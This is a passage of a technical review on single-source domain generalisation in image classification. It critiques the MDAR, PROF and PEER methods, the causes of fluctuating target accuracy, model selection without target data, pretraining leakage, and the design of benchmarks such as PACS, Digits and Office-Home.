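| Digits | SVHN | 27.83 | 3.58 | 2.51 |
| Office-Home | Product | 68.73 | 7.46 | 2.74 |
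| Office-Home | Art | 52.78 | 10.63 | 3.49 |
| Office-Home | Clipart | 40.19 | 2.17 | 2.17 |

The three PACS targets fall in the expected order, but they would do so by chance one time in six. On Digits, USPS is the easiest target and the nearest by dataset distance, yet its accuracy is the second least stable with both methods. With L2D, a method with a trained generator, USPS fluctuates the most of any digit target (4.44), but it fluctuates the least under plain training (0.32) and with PROF, a remedy described below (1.11). On Office-Home the relation is closer to the reverse, since Clipart is the hardest target and the steadiest.

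Cho and Lee do report the expected order on Digits, but they base it on a second set of MDAR variances that contradicts the first. The variances in the second set are 1.211 for USPS, 1.1795 for MNIST-M, 4.938 for SYN and 5.106 for SVHN. Even these don't quite follow the reported order, because the variance for USPS is slightly higher than that for MNIST-M.

Their account may still explain part of the fluctuation. A network can swap one source-predictive feature for another without raising its source loss, and the swap can greatly change its accuracy on sketches. But the size of the gap poorly predicts on which targets accuracy will fluctuate.

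### Do later augmentations overwrite earlier features?

Cho and colleagues emphasise more the order in which the network is trained on the altered images. An augmentation that makes images look very different from earlier ones forces the network to adjust, which makes it lose features it had learned. They compare this to forgetting in networks trained on one task after another.

To look for such changes, they trained a small network on augmented MNIST digits and compared its layers with those of the same network before the augmented training. Their measure, centred kernel alignment, is 1 when two sets of features match perfectly. As training went on, the later layers became less similar to their original state.

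This shows that the features change, but not necessarily that the change is harmful. The starting network had received only plain training, which gives about 49% accuracy on the digit targets. Training with RandAugment raises that to 74%, and the features have to change for accuracy to rise that much. A more direct test of forgetting would be to check whether the network gets worse at the first augmentations after training on later ones.

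They also argue from a comparison of three training methods on Digits. Their printed averages suggest that stronger augmentation brings both higher accuracy and more fluctuation:

| Training | Accuracy | Average variance as printed | Average of the four targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 49.29 | 1.33 | 2.39 |
| RandAugment | 73.98 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| PDEN | 74.77 | 2.99 | 2.99 |

The first printed average is wrong. The variances in that row are 4.76 for SVHN, 2.77 for MNIST-M, 1.72 for SYN and 0.32 for USPS, which average 2.39. The row appears to be plain training, because the other two rows match the values for RandAugment and PDEN elsewhere in the paper. With the corrected average, random augmentation goes with less fluctuation than plain training, both on average and on every target except USPS. PDEN still has the most fluctuation, so some augmentations may destabilise training, but the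 table does not support the claim that augmentation in general does.

The four variances in the PDEN row are identical to those that Cho and Lee reported for MDAR two years earlier, and so are the PDEN variances for PACS and Office-Home. On Office-Home the accuracies match as well, so the scores listed for PDEN there may belong to MDAR. On Digits, however, the table pairs MDAR's variances with PDEN's published accuracy of 74.77% rather than MDAR's 78.80%, so the accuracy and variances in this row seem to come from different networks. MDAR borrows parts of PDEN's design, which may explain why its variances are labelled PDEN.

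### Ordinary randomness

Arpit and colleagues found that target accuracy fluctuated widely during ordinary training on several source domains, without an alignment loss or a series of image generators. They attribute the instability largely to chance in the training process, such as the random seed. They also cite earlier experiments in which networks with nearly the same source accuracy differed widely in accuracy on shifted data. Many solutions fit the source images, and because each training step uses a random batch, the network can move among them.

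They describe the cost of this randomness with a bias-variance decomposition. Let $f_{\mathcal T}$ be the prediction of a network trained on a random sample $\mathcal T$ of source data, and $\bar f$ the prediction obtained by averaging the class scores of all such networks. For images and labels from the target domain,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}(y,f_{\mathcal T}(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}(y,\bar f(x))\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar f(x),f_{\mathcal T}(x))\big]$$

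The left side is the average cross-entropy of a single network. The first term on the right is the loss of the averaged prediction, and the second measures how far the predictions of single networks are from that average.

Suppose there are two classes, and two networks give the correct one probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their losses are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20. Averaging their scores gives a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. The difference, 0.51, is the extra loss, on average, from using one network picked at random. Averaging removes this extra loss but not the 0.69, so if all the networks rely on pasture, their average does too.

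Running many networks is expensive, so Arpit and colleagues average the *weights* of one network over its training, starting soon after the beginning:

$$\hat\theta_t=\frac{1}{t-t_0+1}\sum_{t'=t_0}^{t}\theta_{t'}$$

A Taylor expansion of each earlier network's output around $\hat\theta_t$ shows why averaging weights resembles averaging predictions. The first-order terms cancel in the average because the weights' deviations from their mean sum to zero. The second-order terms need not vanish, but they were close to zero in the experiments.

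On the four camera-trap locations, weight averaging raised the rank correlation between source and target accuracy to 0.90, 0.83, 0.67 and 0.52. Across five benchmarks, it raised average target accuracy from 64.0% to 66.5%, and combining the predictions of several averaged networks gave 68.0%. Combining averaged networks did not improve the rank correlation everywhere; at one location the correlation was 0.38, compared with 0.59 for a combination of unaveraged networks.

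Cho and colleagues accept that chance plays a part but consider lost features the main cause of the fluctuation. Their own results for plain training suggest otherwise, since the variance is 2.39 without any augmentation, and successive augmentations cannot explain that. Chance may cause some of the fluctuation, and strong, changing augmentations may add to it. To separate the two effects, one could train several networks from different seeds with no augmentation, with one fixed augmentation and with a changing series. If lost features are the main cause, test accuracy should fluctuate clearly more with the changing series than with the fixed augmentation.

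### PROF: guidance from a pretrained network

The first remedy is PROF, which Cho and Lee proposed in 2023. They start from an imaginary "oracle" that can tell domain-invariant features from the rest. In its place they use RegNetY-16GF, a large network pretrained on billions of Instagram images and then on ImageNet, on the grounds that such networks tend to cope better with unseen domains. For PACS, training goes as follows:

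1. Fine-tune the oracle on the source photographs, then freeze its feature extractor $H_o$.
2. Give the smaller network, called the task model, plain training on the same photographs.
3. Train a generator that makes an altered copy $\bar x$ of each photograph $x$. The generator's loss is high if the task model or the oracle no longer gives the copy its original label.
4. Pass each image through both feature extractors and then through a shared projection $V$, and compare the two results with the Barlow Twins loss.
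5. Train the task model to classify $x$ and $\bar x$ correctly while keeping its features close to the oracle's. Halfway through, stop updating the generator, and later start again with a new one.

The added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{PROF}=\sum_{x'\in\{x,\bar x\}}\mathrm{BT}\big(V(H(x')),\,V(H_o(x'))\big)$$

Ordinary alignment compares one network's features for two images, whereas PROF compares two networks' features for the same image. PROF therefore trains the task model to be invariant to an image alteration only if the oracle is. The extra information comes from the oracle's pretraining, which covered far more than the source domain. If the oracle's features encode the pasture behind a cow, PROF trains the task model to encode it too.

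The next table compares PROF with MDAR. Variances are averages over the targets.

| Source | Accuracy, MDAR | Accuracy, PROF | Variance, MDAR | Variance, PROF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS: Photo | 56.45 | 56.52 | 5.28 | 3.02 |
| PACS: Art | 65.65 | 69.09 | 8.78 | 5.12 |
| PACS: Cartoon | 59.37 | 61.20 | 3.62 | 3.35 |
| PACS: Sketch | 52.06 | 50.72 | 1.93 | 6.48 |
| Digits: MNIST | 78.80 | 81.82 | 2.99 | 1.58 |
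| Office-Home: Real-world | 54.34 | 57.07 | 6.75 | 5.56 |

(For Cartoon, the paper prints an average accuracy of 62.04% for PROF, but the three target scores average 61.20%.)

With photographs as the source, fluctuation fell on all three targets, from 3.39 to 1.27 on paintings, from 5.22 to 2.49 on cartoons and from 7.23 to 5.30 on sketches. The typical swing on sketches shrank from 2.7 to 2.3 percentage points. Average accuracy was almost the same as with plain training, because gains on cartoons and sketches offset a five-point loss on paintings. PROF reached 52.46% on paintings, even though the oracle itself classified 75.16% of them correctly.

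The oracle was also far ahead on the other targets, averaging 73.15%. Cho and Lee acknowledge the question of why not simply use the oracle, and they answer that comparisons in this field fix the backbone. This is a reason to run the experiment, but not to prefer PROF in practice.

The Digits result relies on an oracle trained on both the source and the target domains, so it is not a single-source result. The researchers used this oracle because RegNetY-16GF did badly on the other digit sets after fine-tuning on MNIST. They say this openly and do not claim a record for the 81.82%. The result shows that a network can learn from a good oracle, but training such an oracle requires target-domain data, which single-source generalisation rules out.

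PROF made training much less stable when sketches were the source. The variance rose from 2.46 to 10.41 on photographs and from 2.33 to 7.99 on paintings, but barely changed on cartoons. Cho and Lee suspect a weak oracle, whose accuracy was 51.61% on photographs, 39.39% on paintings and 56.85% on cartoons. This explanation fits paintings, where the oracle was less accurate than MDAR alone (47.83%). It fits photographs less well, because the oracle was more accurate there than MDAR alone (48.03%), yet the fluctuation grew most. Someone with only sketches could not have found out beforehand that this oracle would do harm.

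Using PROF and MDAR together gave mixed results. With AlexNet, accuracy stayed at 56.46%. The variance was higher on paintings and cartoons, but lower on sketches, than with MDAR alone. With ResNet-18, each method alone reached 57.80% and the combination reached 60.03%. Cho and Lee suggest that the choice of network matters but have no definite explanation.

### PEER: averaging a network's own past

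PEER (Parameter-Space Ensemble with Entropy Regularization) does without the outside oracle. Cho and colleagues use two copies of the same network. A *proxy model* trains on the augmented images, and a *task model* averages the proxy's past states and guides its training:

1. Give the task model plain training on the source domain, and copy it to make the proxy.
2. Choose a number and strength of RandAugment operations at random.
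3. Train the proxy for ten epochs on the original images and their altered copies. An extra loss pulls its features for each copy towards the frozen task model's features for the original.
4. Save a snapshot of the proxy's weights, and set the task model's weights to the average of all snapshots so far.
5. Choose new augmentation settings and repeat. At the end, keep the task model and discard the proxy.

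With $H_p$ and $C_p$ for the proxy, $H_f$ for the task model and $R$ for a shared projection, the proxy minimises

$$\sum_{x'\in\{x,\bar x\}}\mathcal{L}_{CE}\big(C_p(H_p(x')),y\big)+w\,\mathrm{BT}\big(R(H_f(x)),\,R(H_p(\bar x))\big)$$

If the two models were identical, the second term would be an ordinary alignment loss. PEER is therefore still a form of augment-and-align, but it uses a slowly changing reference instead of the network's current features.

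The reference changes slowly because of how the average works. When the $m$-th snapshot $\theta_m$ arrives, the task model moves by only $1/m$ of the difference:

$$\theta_f\leftarrow\theta_f+\frac{1}{m}\,(\theta_m-\theta_f)$$

By the 20th snapshot on PACS, the newest one has a weight of 5%. This limits the damage from a single bad set of augmentations, but also how much a good set can correct earlier mistakes.

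Averaging weights is useful only if the snapshots are similar enough. Two networks can compute much the same function with different weights, and averaging those weights may produce a useless network. All of PEER's snapshots descend from the same starting network, and the feature loss is meant to keep them close. Cho and colleagues tested this on Digits by mixing the weights of an early and a late proxy. The mixture performed better when training had included the feature loss, especially on SVHN.

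PEER raised average accuracy on all four benchmarks:

| | PACS | Digits | Office-Home | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, plain training | 46.39 | 49.29 | 53.90 | 76.87 |
| Accuracy, RandAugment | 55.59 | 73.98 | 50.01 | 72.44 |
| Accuracy, PEER | 59.42 | 81.06 | 60.63 | 79.10 |
| Variance, RandAugment | 4.02 | 1.52 | 2.80 | 2.20 |
| Variance, PEER | 3.59 | 1.36 | 2.40 | 1.92 |

The gains on Office-Home and VLCS are notable because RandAugment alone did worse there than plain training. PEER beats plain training on all three Office-Home targets, but on VLCS, plain training is still better on SUN09 (74.25% against 72.56% for PEER).

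The effect on stability is much smaller. PEER lowered the average variance by 11 to 14%. For Office-Home, the paper reports averages of 1.89 and 1.31, a fall of nearly a third, but the variances for its three targets actually average 2.80 and 2.40. On Art, the variance rose from 3.49 to 3.99. Such heavy averaging should smooth the later part of the curve far more than this. Perhaps much of the remaining variance comes from the rise in accuracy early in training, which the measure counts as fluctuation.

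An ablation removes one part of PEER at a time:

| Version | PACS | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| RandAugment alone | 55.59 | 73.98 |
| PEER without augmentation | 49.28 | 50.68 |
| PEER without weight averaging | 55.25 | 74.46 |
| PEER without the feature loss | 53.51 | 80.72 |
| Full PEER | 59.42 | 81.06 |

Augmentation matters most on both benchmarks. On Digits, nearly all the remaining gain comes from weight averaging, and the feature loss adds about a third of a point. On PACS, neither part helps on its own, and averaging without the feature loss lowers accuracy. This fits the idea that PACS snapshots drift too far apart to average well. But the drop was uneven, since accuracy without the feature loss was slightly higher on paintings (63.20% against 62.66%) and 12 points lower on sketches.

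Accuracy on individual domains can change by more than that while the average changes little. Removing the projection $R$ lowered average accuracy on Digits by only 1.38 points, from 81.06% to 79.68%, but accuracy rose by 16 points on MNIST-M and fell by 14 on SYN. It is unclear why a small design change should favour one unseen domain so strongly over another, and nothing in the source data would have helped to choose between the two versions.

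The headline PACS figure of 59.42% also needs some caution. The paper uses $w=2$, a Barlow Twins weight of 0.005 and a new snapshot every ten epochs, but in its comparison of settings this combination gives target scores that average 57.76%. That is still two points above RandAugment, but it roughly halves the gain. Changing the settings made little difference, except that taking a snapshot after every epoch lowered accuracy to 55.51%. By default Cho and colleagues tuned the settings on target data, although they also show that a validation set of altered source images would have led to similar choices.

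PEER also works with other backbones. On PACS it reached 63.88% with ResNet-18, 10 points more than RandAugment, and 67.36% with a vision transformer, 14 points more. On the camera-trap images it raised the average from 23.21% to 27.70%. Its ResNet-18 score is close to the best for training on photographs alone, but below the 65.3% that BiSDG reached in 2026. BiSDG also scored higher on Digits, with 82.7% against PEER's 81.06%.

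### Does a steadier curve mean domain-invariant features?

Domain invariance is about how features relate to labels in different domains, whereas fluctuation is about how one network's accuracy in one domain changes over time. A classifier that always goes by texture, as in the earlier worked example, gets 50% of sketches right at every stage, so its accuracy curve would be flat even though its features are not domain-invariant. A feature extractor could also be domain-invariant while the classifier on top of it kept changing, which would make accuracy go up and down.

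In the published results, steady test accuracy does not always come with good generalisation. With photographs as the PACS source, PROF's accuracy was steadiest on paintings, the one target on which it did worse than plain training. Among the four PACS sources, MDAR's accuracy fluctuated least when it was trained on sketches, which also gave its lowest accuracy, and most when it was trained on paintings, which gave its highest. Cho and colleagues compared PEER with a frozen pretrained teacher much like PROF's oracle, using RandAugment for both. The teacher often reduced fluctuation more than PEER did, but its accuracy on PACS was 56.50%, against PEER's 59.42%.

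Weight averaging also helps when the domain doesn't change. Arpit and colleagues mixed all the domains of each benchmark and split the images at random into training and test sets. Averaging raised test accuracy from 94.39% to 96.77% on PACS and from 77.09% to 83.56% on Office-Home. Domain invariance can't explain these gains, because the training and test images came from the same mixture. Some of PEER's improvement on unseen domains may likewise come from a generally better classifier.

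We learn more from fluctuating test accuracy than we would from steady accuracy. If two stages of training have the same source accuracy but differ by several points on sketches, the network has changed in a way that affects accuracy on sketches but not source accuracy. We would expect this if photographs alone are not enough to determine which features are stable. Averaging the two stages gives a compromise that may still rely on texture.

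A more direct check, which neither paper reports, would be to repeat the two-classifier test from the previous section at several stages of training. The gap between the classifier fitted to photographs and the one fitted to sketches should shrink if PROF or PEER made the features more domain-invariant, but stay as large as before if they only steadied the final classifier.

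## How far the benchmarks can be trusted

A published score depends on which checkpoint the researcher kept, the learning rate, the weight of the alignment loss and other settings. Choosing these by target accuracy gives a higher score, but it uses target data.

### Choosing a network without target data

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, measured how the way settings are picked affects results with several source domains. They built DomainBed, a suite of seven datasets, and compared plain training with eight methods designed for domain generalisation, including invariant risk minimisation (IRM). They tried 20 random settings for each method and test domain, and picked the best in three different ways. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

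| Settings chosen by accuracy on | Coloured MNIST, plain | Coloured MNIST, IRM | All datasets, plain | All datasets, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the source domains | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 67.2 |
| Source domains left out of training in turn | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 64.7 |
| Target images | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.4 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no method beat plain training by more than one point on average across all datasets, however they chose the settings. On Coloured MNIST, IRM beat plain training by almost 12 points, but only when they used target images to choose the settings. When colour predicts the label in the source domains, networks that rely on colour score better on held-out source images, so choosing settings by those scores rules out the ones with which IRM works. They conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings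 is incomplete.

Their plain training was also a stronger baseline than the one in most single-source tables because, except on the digit datasets, it included random crops, flips, colour changes and some greyscale images. An alignment method should likewise have to beat plain training on the same altered images. Plain alignment failed to do so in the PACS ablation by Chen, Gao and colleagues.

A learner with only one source domain cannot hold out another for validation. In *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization*, Efthymiadis, Tolias and Chum (2024) build a substitute validation set from the source images. They sort 76 image operations into ten groups by type and alter every held-out source image ten times, once with a random operation from each group. If training used the same operations, high validation accuracy might show only that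 the network had been trained on them. They therefore train with half of the groups, validate with the other half, swap the halves and average the two results. After choosing the settings, they train a final network using all the operations.

They trained more than 4,500 networks on seven combinations of dataset and backbone. Choosing the method and learning rate on the altered images gave, on average, over 98% of the accuracy achieved by choosing on the test set. It also gave a relative gain of 15.4% over choosing on unaltered source images. When they tuned only the learning rate, the gain was one percentage point.

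In a comparison of six training methods, accuracy on unaltered source images had a weak negative correlation with target accuracy. Using altered images to choose the method instead raised the chosen method's accuracy by 22.2 points on PACS. However, six methods are too few for a reliable correlation, and one method scored misleadingly well on the altered images, perhaps because its training already used some of the operations that altered them.

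The method developed alongside this procedure has no alignment loss. It trains one network on each photograph and a map of its edges. With ResNet-18 and settings chosen using only source data, it reached 65.85% on PACS, slightly above BiSDG's 65.3%. In NICO++, all the images are photographs and the domains are environments such as grass, rock and water. The method improved accuracy much less there than on PACS, from 23.8% to 27.3%.

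Validation on altered images assumes that the alterations resemble the shift the network will face. A network that relies on pasture would still do well on this validation set, because general-purpose alterations leave the pasture in place. *TopoGeoScore* (2026) proposes choosing between training checkpoints by the geometry of the source representations, without any target images. This may work if most real shifts have something in common, but the earlier example of two worlds with identical photographs shows that it cannot work in every case.

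Selecting a model on target data inflates its measured accuracy less when the same network is tested on several targets. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared this with selection on source data in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*. For one group of NICO++ domains, selecting on target data added 1.26 points of accuracy with one target and 0.72 points with three. Single-source benchmarks usually test each network on three or four targets, which already reduces this effect. However, testing on several targets does not help when a whole field repeatedly uses the same ones. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls benchmarking domain generalisation contradictory because every evaluation uses data that should be unseen.

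### What the backbone saw earlier

On PACS, Office-Home and VLCS, "one training domain" describes only the last stage of training. The network has usually learned to classify more than a million ImageNet pictures beforehand, nearly all of them photographs. Digits does not have this problem, because its small network starts from random weights.

Efthymiadis and colleagues use only photographs as the PACS source because the network has already been pretrained on photographs. If it were then trained on sketches, it would have learned from two domains, and a test on photographs would not be a test on a new domain. Averages over all four PACS sources include such cases.

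Yu and colleagues estimated how much of a benchmark score comes from ImageNet. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on labelled ImageNet images and trained it on three of a benchmark's domains, updating either the whole network or only its last layer. Updating only the last layer leaves the ImageNet features unchanged. They also measured each test domain's distance from ImageNet with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the average and spread of two image sets' features.

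| Test domain | FID from ImageNet | Accuracy, last layer only | Accuracy, whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home: Real-world | 57.0 | 79.7 | 75.7 |
| Office-Home: Art | 62.2 | 64.0 | 61.1 |
| Office-Home: Product | 78.3 | 77.7 | 73.9 |
| Office-Home: Clipart | 92.3 | 50.3 | 51.1 |
| PACS: Art | 128.1 | 71.8 | 86.1 |
| PACS: Cartoon | 148.5 | 53.8 | 80.4 |
| PACS: Sketch | 209.7 | 45.9 | 77.1 |

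Training the whole network lowers accuracy on the three targets nearest to ImageNet. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that pretraining leaks information about the test domain. The leak seems to matter little for sketches, where training the whole network raises accuracy by 31 points.

These results suggest another explanation for the single-source scores on Office-Home and VLCS. ImageNet features may already suit the photographic targets, and heavy augmentation may damage them. Yu and colleagues cite a theoretical result that fine-tuning can distort good pretrained features. PEER may do better on these benchmarks partly because averaging its snapshots limits how far the network drifts. Training only the last layer on the one source domain would test this explanation with little compute.

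Yu and colleagues then reran ten methods starting from MoCo-v2, a network pretrained on ImageNet images without their labels. Compared with the older leaderboard, the accuracy of plain training fell from 85.5% to 84.1% on PACS and from 66.5% to 57.3% on Office-Home. The ranking also changed. Fishr, which seeks invariance across domains, dropped from third to eighth, and RSC, which suppresses the features a network relies on most, rose from seventh to second. SWAD, a weight-averaging method, stayed first.

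The new ranking agreed better than the old one with a ranking from randomly initialised networks (rank correlations of 0.58 and 0.26 respectively). But the comparison covers only ten methods, and many of them score almost the same. In a further test with a vision transformer, the methods ranked second to seventh were within 0.4 points of each other. MoCo-v2 was also trained on the ImageNet photographs, so using it removes the influence of the labels but not of the photographs.

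Sketches are also a concern when the backbone was trained on web images. CLIP, which learned from captioned web images, recognises sketches and paintings far better than networks trained on ImageNet. An earlier study removed close copies of the test images from CLIP's training data and found that the model still generalised well. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) objects that the remaining data still contained many sketches, paintings, clip art and similar images, which it calls *renditions*.

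To count renditions in web data, researchers labelled 19,000 random web images by hand and trained classifiers to sort the rest. Images counted as natural if they had fine texture and as renditions if their texture was flat or simplified. By a strict count, 7.9% of about 200 million web images, or some 16 million, were renditions. The share was still 6.4% in the earlier study's data, which excluded the close copies.

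The same count for ImageNet gives 0.4%, about 5,000 images. With the strict threshold, 98% of the flagged web images were flagged correctly, but precision is probably lower on ImageNet, where renditions are rarer. An ImageNet backbone was therefore trained on at most a small number of sketches, compared with the millions available to a web-trained one. PROF's oracle was pretrained on Instagram images, which very likely included drawings too.

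Mayilvahanan and colleagues also trained CLIP on 57 million natural images only. This model did noticeably worse on renditions than CLIP trained on unfiltered web data, and they conclude that much of CLIP's success on renditions comes from training on them. They also found that in the test sets of several DomainNet domains, including "real", at least 5% of the images are of the opposite type, such as renditions among natural images. DomainNet's "real" training images therefore probably include some drawings, so even a network without pretraining would be trained on them.

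*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) controls for pretraining by dividing the target images instead. CLIP-style models turn images and text into vectors, so how close an image is to its class name can be measured. This closeness predicted success better than the similarity between test and pretraining images did. The paper proposes reporting results separately for target images that the pretrained model already places near their class name and for the rest. Fine-tuned models perform poorly on the second group. Low closeness may also mark images that are hard to recognise, so the split may not measure exposure during pretraining alone.

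### Whether the targets contain the relevant shift

Even with random initial weights and settings chosen on source data, target accuracy reveals little about unstable features unless the target domain makes them misleading. Baek, Jiang and colleagues, in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, describe a finding by Miller and co-workers known as *accuracy on the line*. Across many networks, source and target accuracy often rise together along a nearly straight line:

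$$\big|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_S(f)) - a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_T(f))\big| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every network } f$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, $a$ is a constant, and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ stretches the accuracy scale near 0% and 100%. If $a$ is positive, the network with the best source accuracy is also a good choice for the target. Many researchers have taken this pattern to mean that spurious correlations rarely do harm.

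Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the pattern instead reveals a fault in the benchmarks. In the earlier worked example, a network that follows shape gets 90% right in both domains. If texture indicated the correct label in 93% of target images instead of 50%, a network that follows texture would still beat the one that follows shape, even though the relation between texture and label had changed. So the test exposes reliance on texture only if texture becomes less reliable than shape. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* similarly states that the target must reverse the non-causal correlation or weaken it enough.

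Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a network that was trained to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays but learned to detect the chest tube that doctors insert after the diagnosis. Testing the network on patients who had not yet been treated would reveal this, but testing it at another hospital would not if most patients with collapsed lungs there also had tubes.

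Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose such reliance, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. They also audit datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection of real-world shifts, and find that most show accuracy on the line. They recommend prioritising datasets without it and not averaging results across datasets.

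The positive correlation in studies of accuracy on the line seems to conflict with the negative correlation that Efthymiadis and colleagues found on PACS. But they compared training methods, whereas studies of accuracy on the line usually include many architectures and kinds of pretraining. A better backbone can raise accuracy on both photographs and sketches, which may produce a positive correlation even if some training methods raise one and lower the other.

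The follow-up by Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, qualifies the first paper's claim. It presents evidence that many benchmarks do contain the relevant shift, but only in some of their images. The researchers trained hundreds or thousands of networks per dataset, recorded which target images each one classified correctly, and searched for a subset on which better source accuracy went with worse target accuracy. Their method, OODSelect, gives each target image a weight between 0 and 1 and minimises

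$$\mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{acc}_S,\ \mathrm{acc}_T^{s}\big)+\lambda\,\big(N-\lVert s\rVert_1\big)^2$$

where $s$ is the list of weights, $\mathrm{acc}_T^{s}$ is accuracy on the selected images, and the second term keeps their number near $N$. They tested each selection on networks that had played no part in the search. The table gives the largest subsets they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

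| Dataset | Test domain | Networks trained | Size of subset | Share of test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Sketch | 2,804 | 250 | 6% |
| VLCS | LabelMe | 4,200 | 800 | 30% |
| Camera traps | One location | 2,980 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Chest X-rays | One hospital system | 1,800 | 55,000 | 77% |

For the camera traps, the correlation was 0.89 over all test images and −0.77 over a selected 1,000. The selected bobcats tended to be half hidden or photographed in infrared, while the excluded ones were in the centre of daylight pictures, much like those in training. The correlation was positive, as usual, over random subsets. It was near zero over the images that networks most often got wrong, so difficulty alone does not explain the negative correlation.

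The low share for PACS suggests that high scores on its sketches are weak evidence that a network has dropped unstable features. But these networks had trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons together, and the share could be much larger with photographs as the only source.

A negative correlation does not prove that an unstable feature is responsible. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to produce one. Labelling errors in the test set could have the same effect. If a horse is mislabelled "dog", a better network is less likely to answer "dog" and be marked correct. Such errors are unlikely to explain the correlation across tens of thousands of X-rays, but they are harder to rule out for 250 sketches.

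Another possible reason that special methods rarely beat plain training is that a method built for one kind of shift may not help with another. *OoD Bench* (2022) distinguishes *diversity shift*, where the target has features that the source lacks, from *correlation shift*, where shared features relate differently to the label. Replacing colour with pencil lines is mainly diversity shift, while Coloured MNIST is an example of correlation shift.

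According to *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), Coloured MNIST has a simple misleading signal that changes strongly, whereas shifts like those in DomainBed can be subtle and involve many features. If so, a benchmark may contain harmful correlations that current methods cannot find. Even a benchmark with a simple signal may not clearly separate methods. In one of the paper's Coloured MNIST tests, plain training trailed a network that saw only grey images by 13 percentage points with 500 training images, but by 3 points with 2,000.

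### What a better test would need

To test whether augmentation invariance brings domain invariance, a benchmark designer must know which factors are stable and choose augmentations that leave some of the unstable ones unchanged. Causal3DIdent, a dataset of rendered objects, has known factors but no second domain in which their relation to the class changes.

Images made with a renderer could test whether alignment makes a network ignore only the features that the augmentation changes. Suppose that in the source images an object's outline indicates its class 90% of the time, while the colour of the light and the texture of the ground each do so 95% of the time. The augmentation changes only the colour of the light. In one target domain, the colour of the light no longer indicates the class, and in another, the texture of the ground no longer does. A network trained with augmentation and alignment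 should keep its accuracy in the first domain and lose much of it in the second. If it did well in both, alignment would be achieving more than the theory predicts.

Some recent work uses parts of this design. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) manually sets how strongly colour is associated with the labels "bus" and "truck". When the strength rose from 0.75 to 0.9, truck accuracy rose by 4.2% on test images with the same bias, but the detection score for trucks fell by 21% on unbiased images. This isolates one unstable factor in a single-source task, but it does not test the effect of alignment when the augmentations miss a factor.

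*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses an image generator to paint four new backgrounds around each training object and leaves the test images unchanged. It evaluates this method on Waterbirds, MetaShift and NICO++, where models fail mainly because of backgrounds or surroundings, the same factor the augmentation changes. Running the same test with edits that leave the background alone would show how much the results depend on that match.

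*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), a benchmark for models that process images and text, tests them on types of spurious correlation that were absent from their fine-tuning data. As the share of misleading examples in the fine-tuning data rose, two models improved on the new types but got worse on ordinary images. Both had extensive pretraining, so the result does not directly apply to networks trained on one domain.

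Researchers should have no access to the target images until they have fixed the method, the augmentations and the settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz rule out rotating the training images for Rotated MNIST, because the designer already knows that the domains differ by rotation. To test the effect of an augmentation that matches the domain difference, researchers should run the method with and without it and report each target separately. In the Coloured MNIST results of *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), standard methods did well in the two domains where colour and label had the usual relation and poorly in the one where it was reversed, and an average partly hides this failure.

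Benchmarks should also report a measurement of the representation alongside accuracy. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) splits the error on unseen domains into components, and an earlier version of the paper measures how easily a classifier can identify the domain from representations of a single class. The two-classifier test described earlier is closer to the definition of domain invariance, because it concerns the relation between representation and label. In the rendered example, the distance between $H(x)$ and $H(\bar{x})$ should be near zero for both targets. But the classifier fitted to the source should perform as well as the one fitted to the target when only the light has changed, and much worse when the ground has changed.
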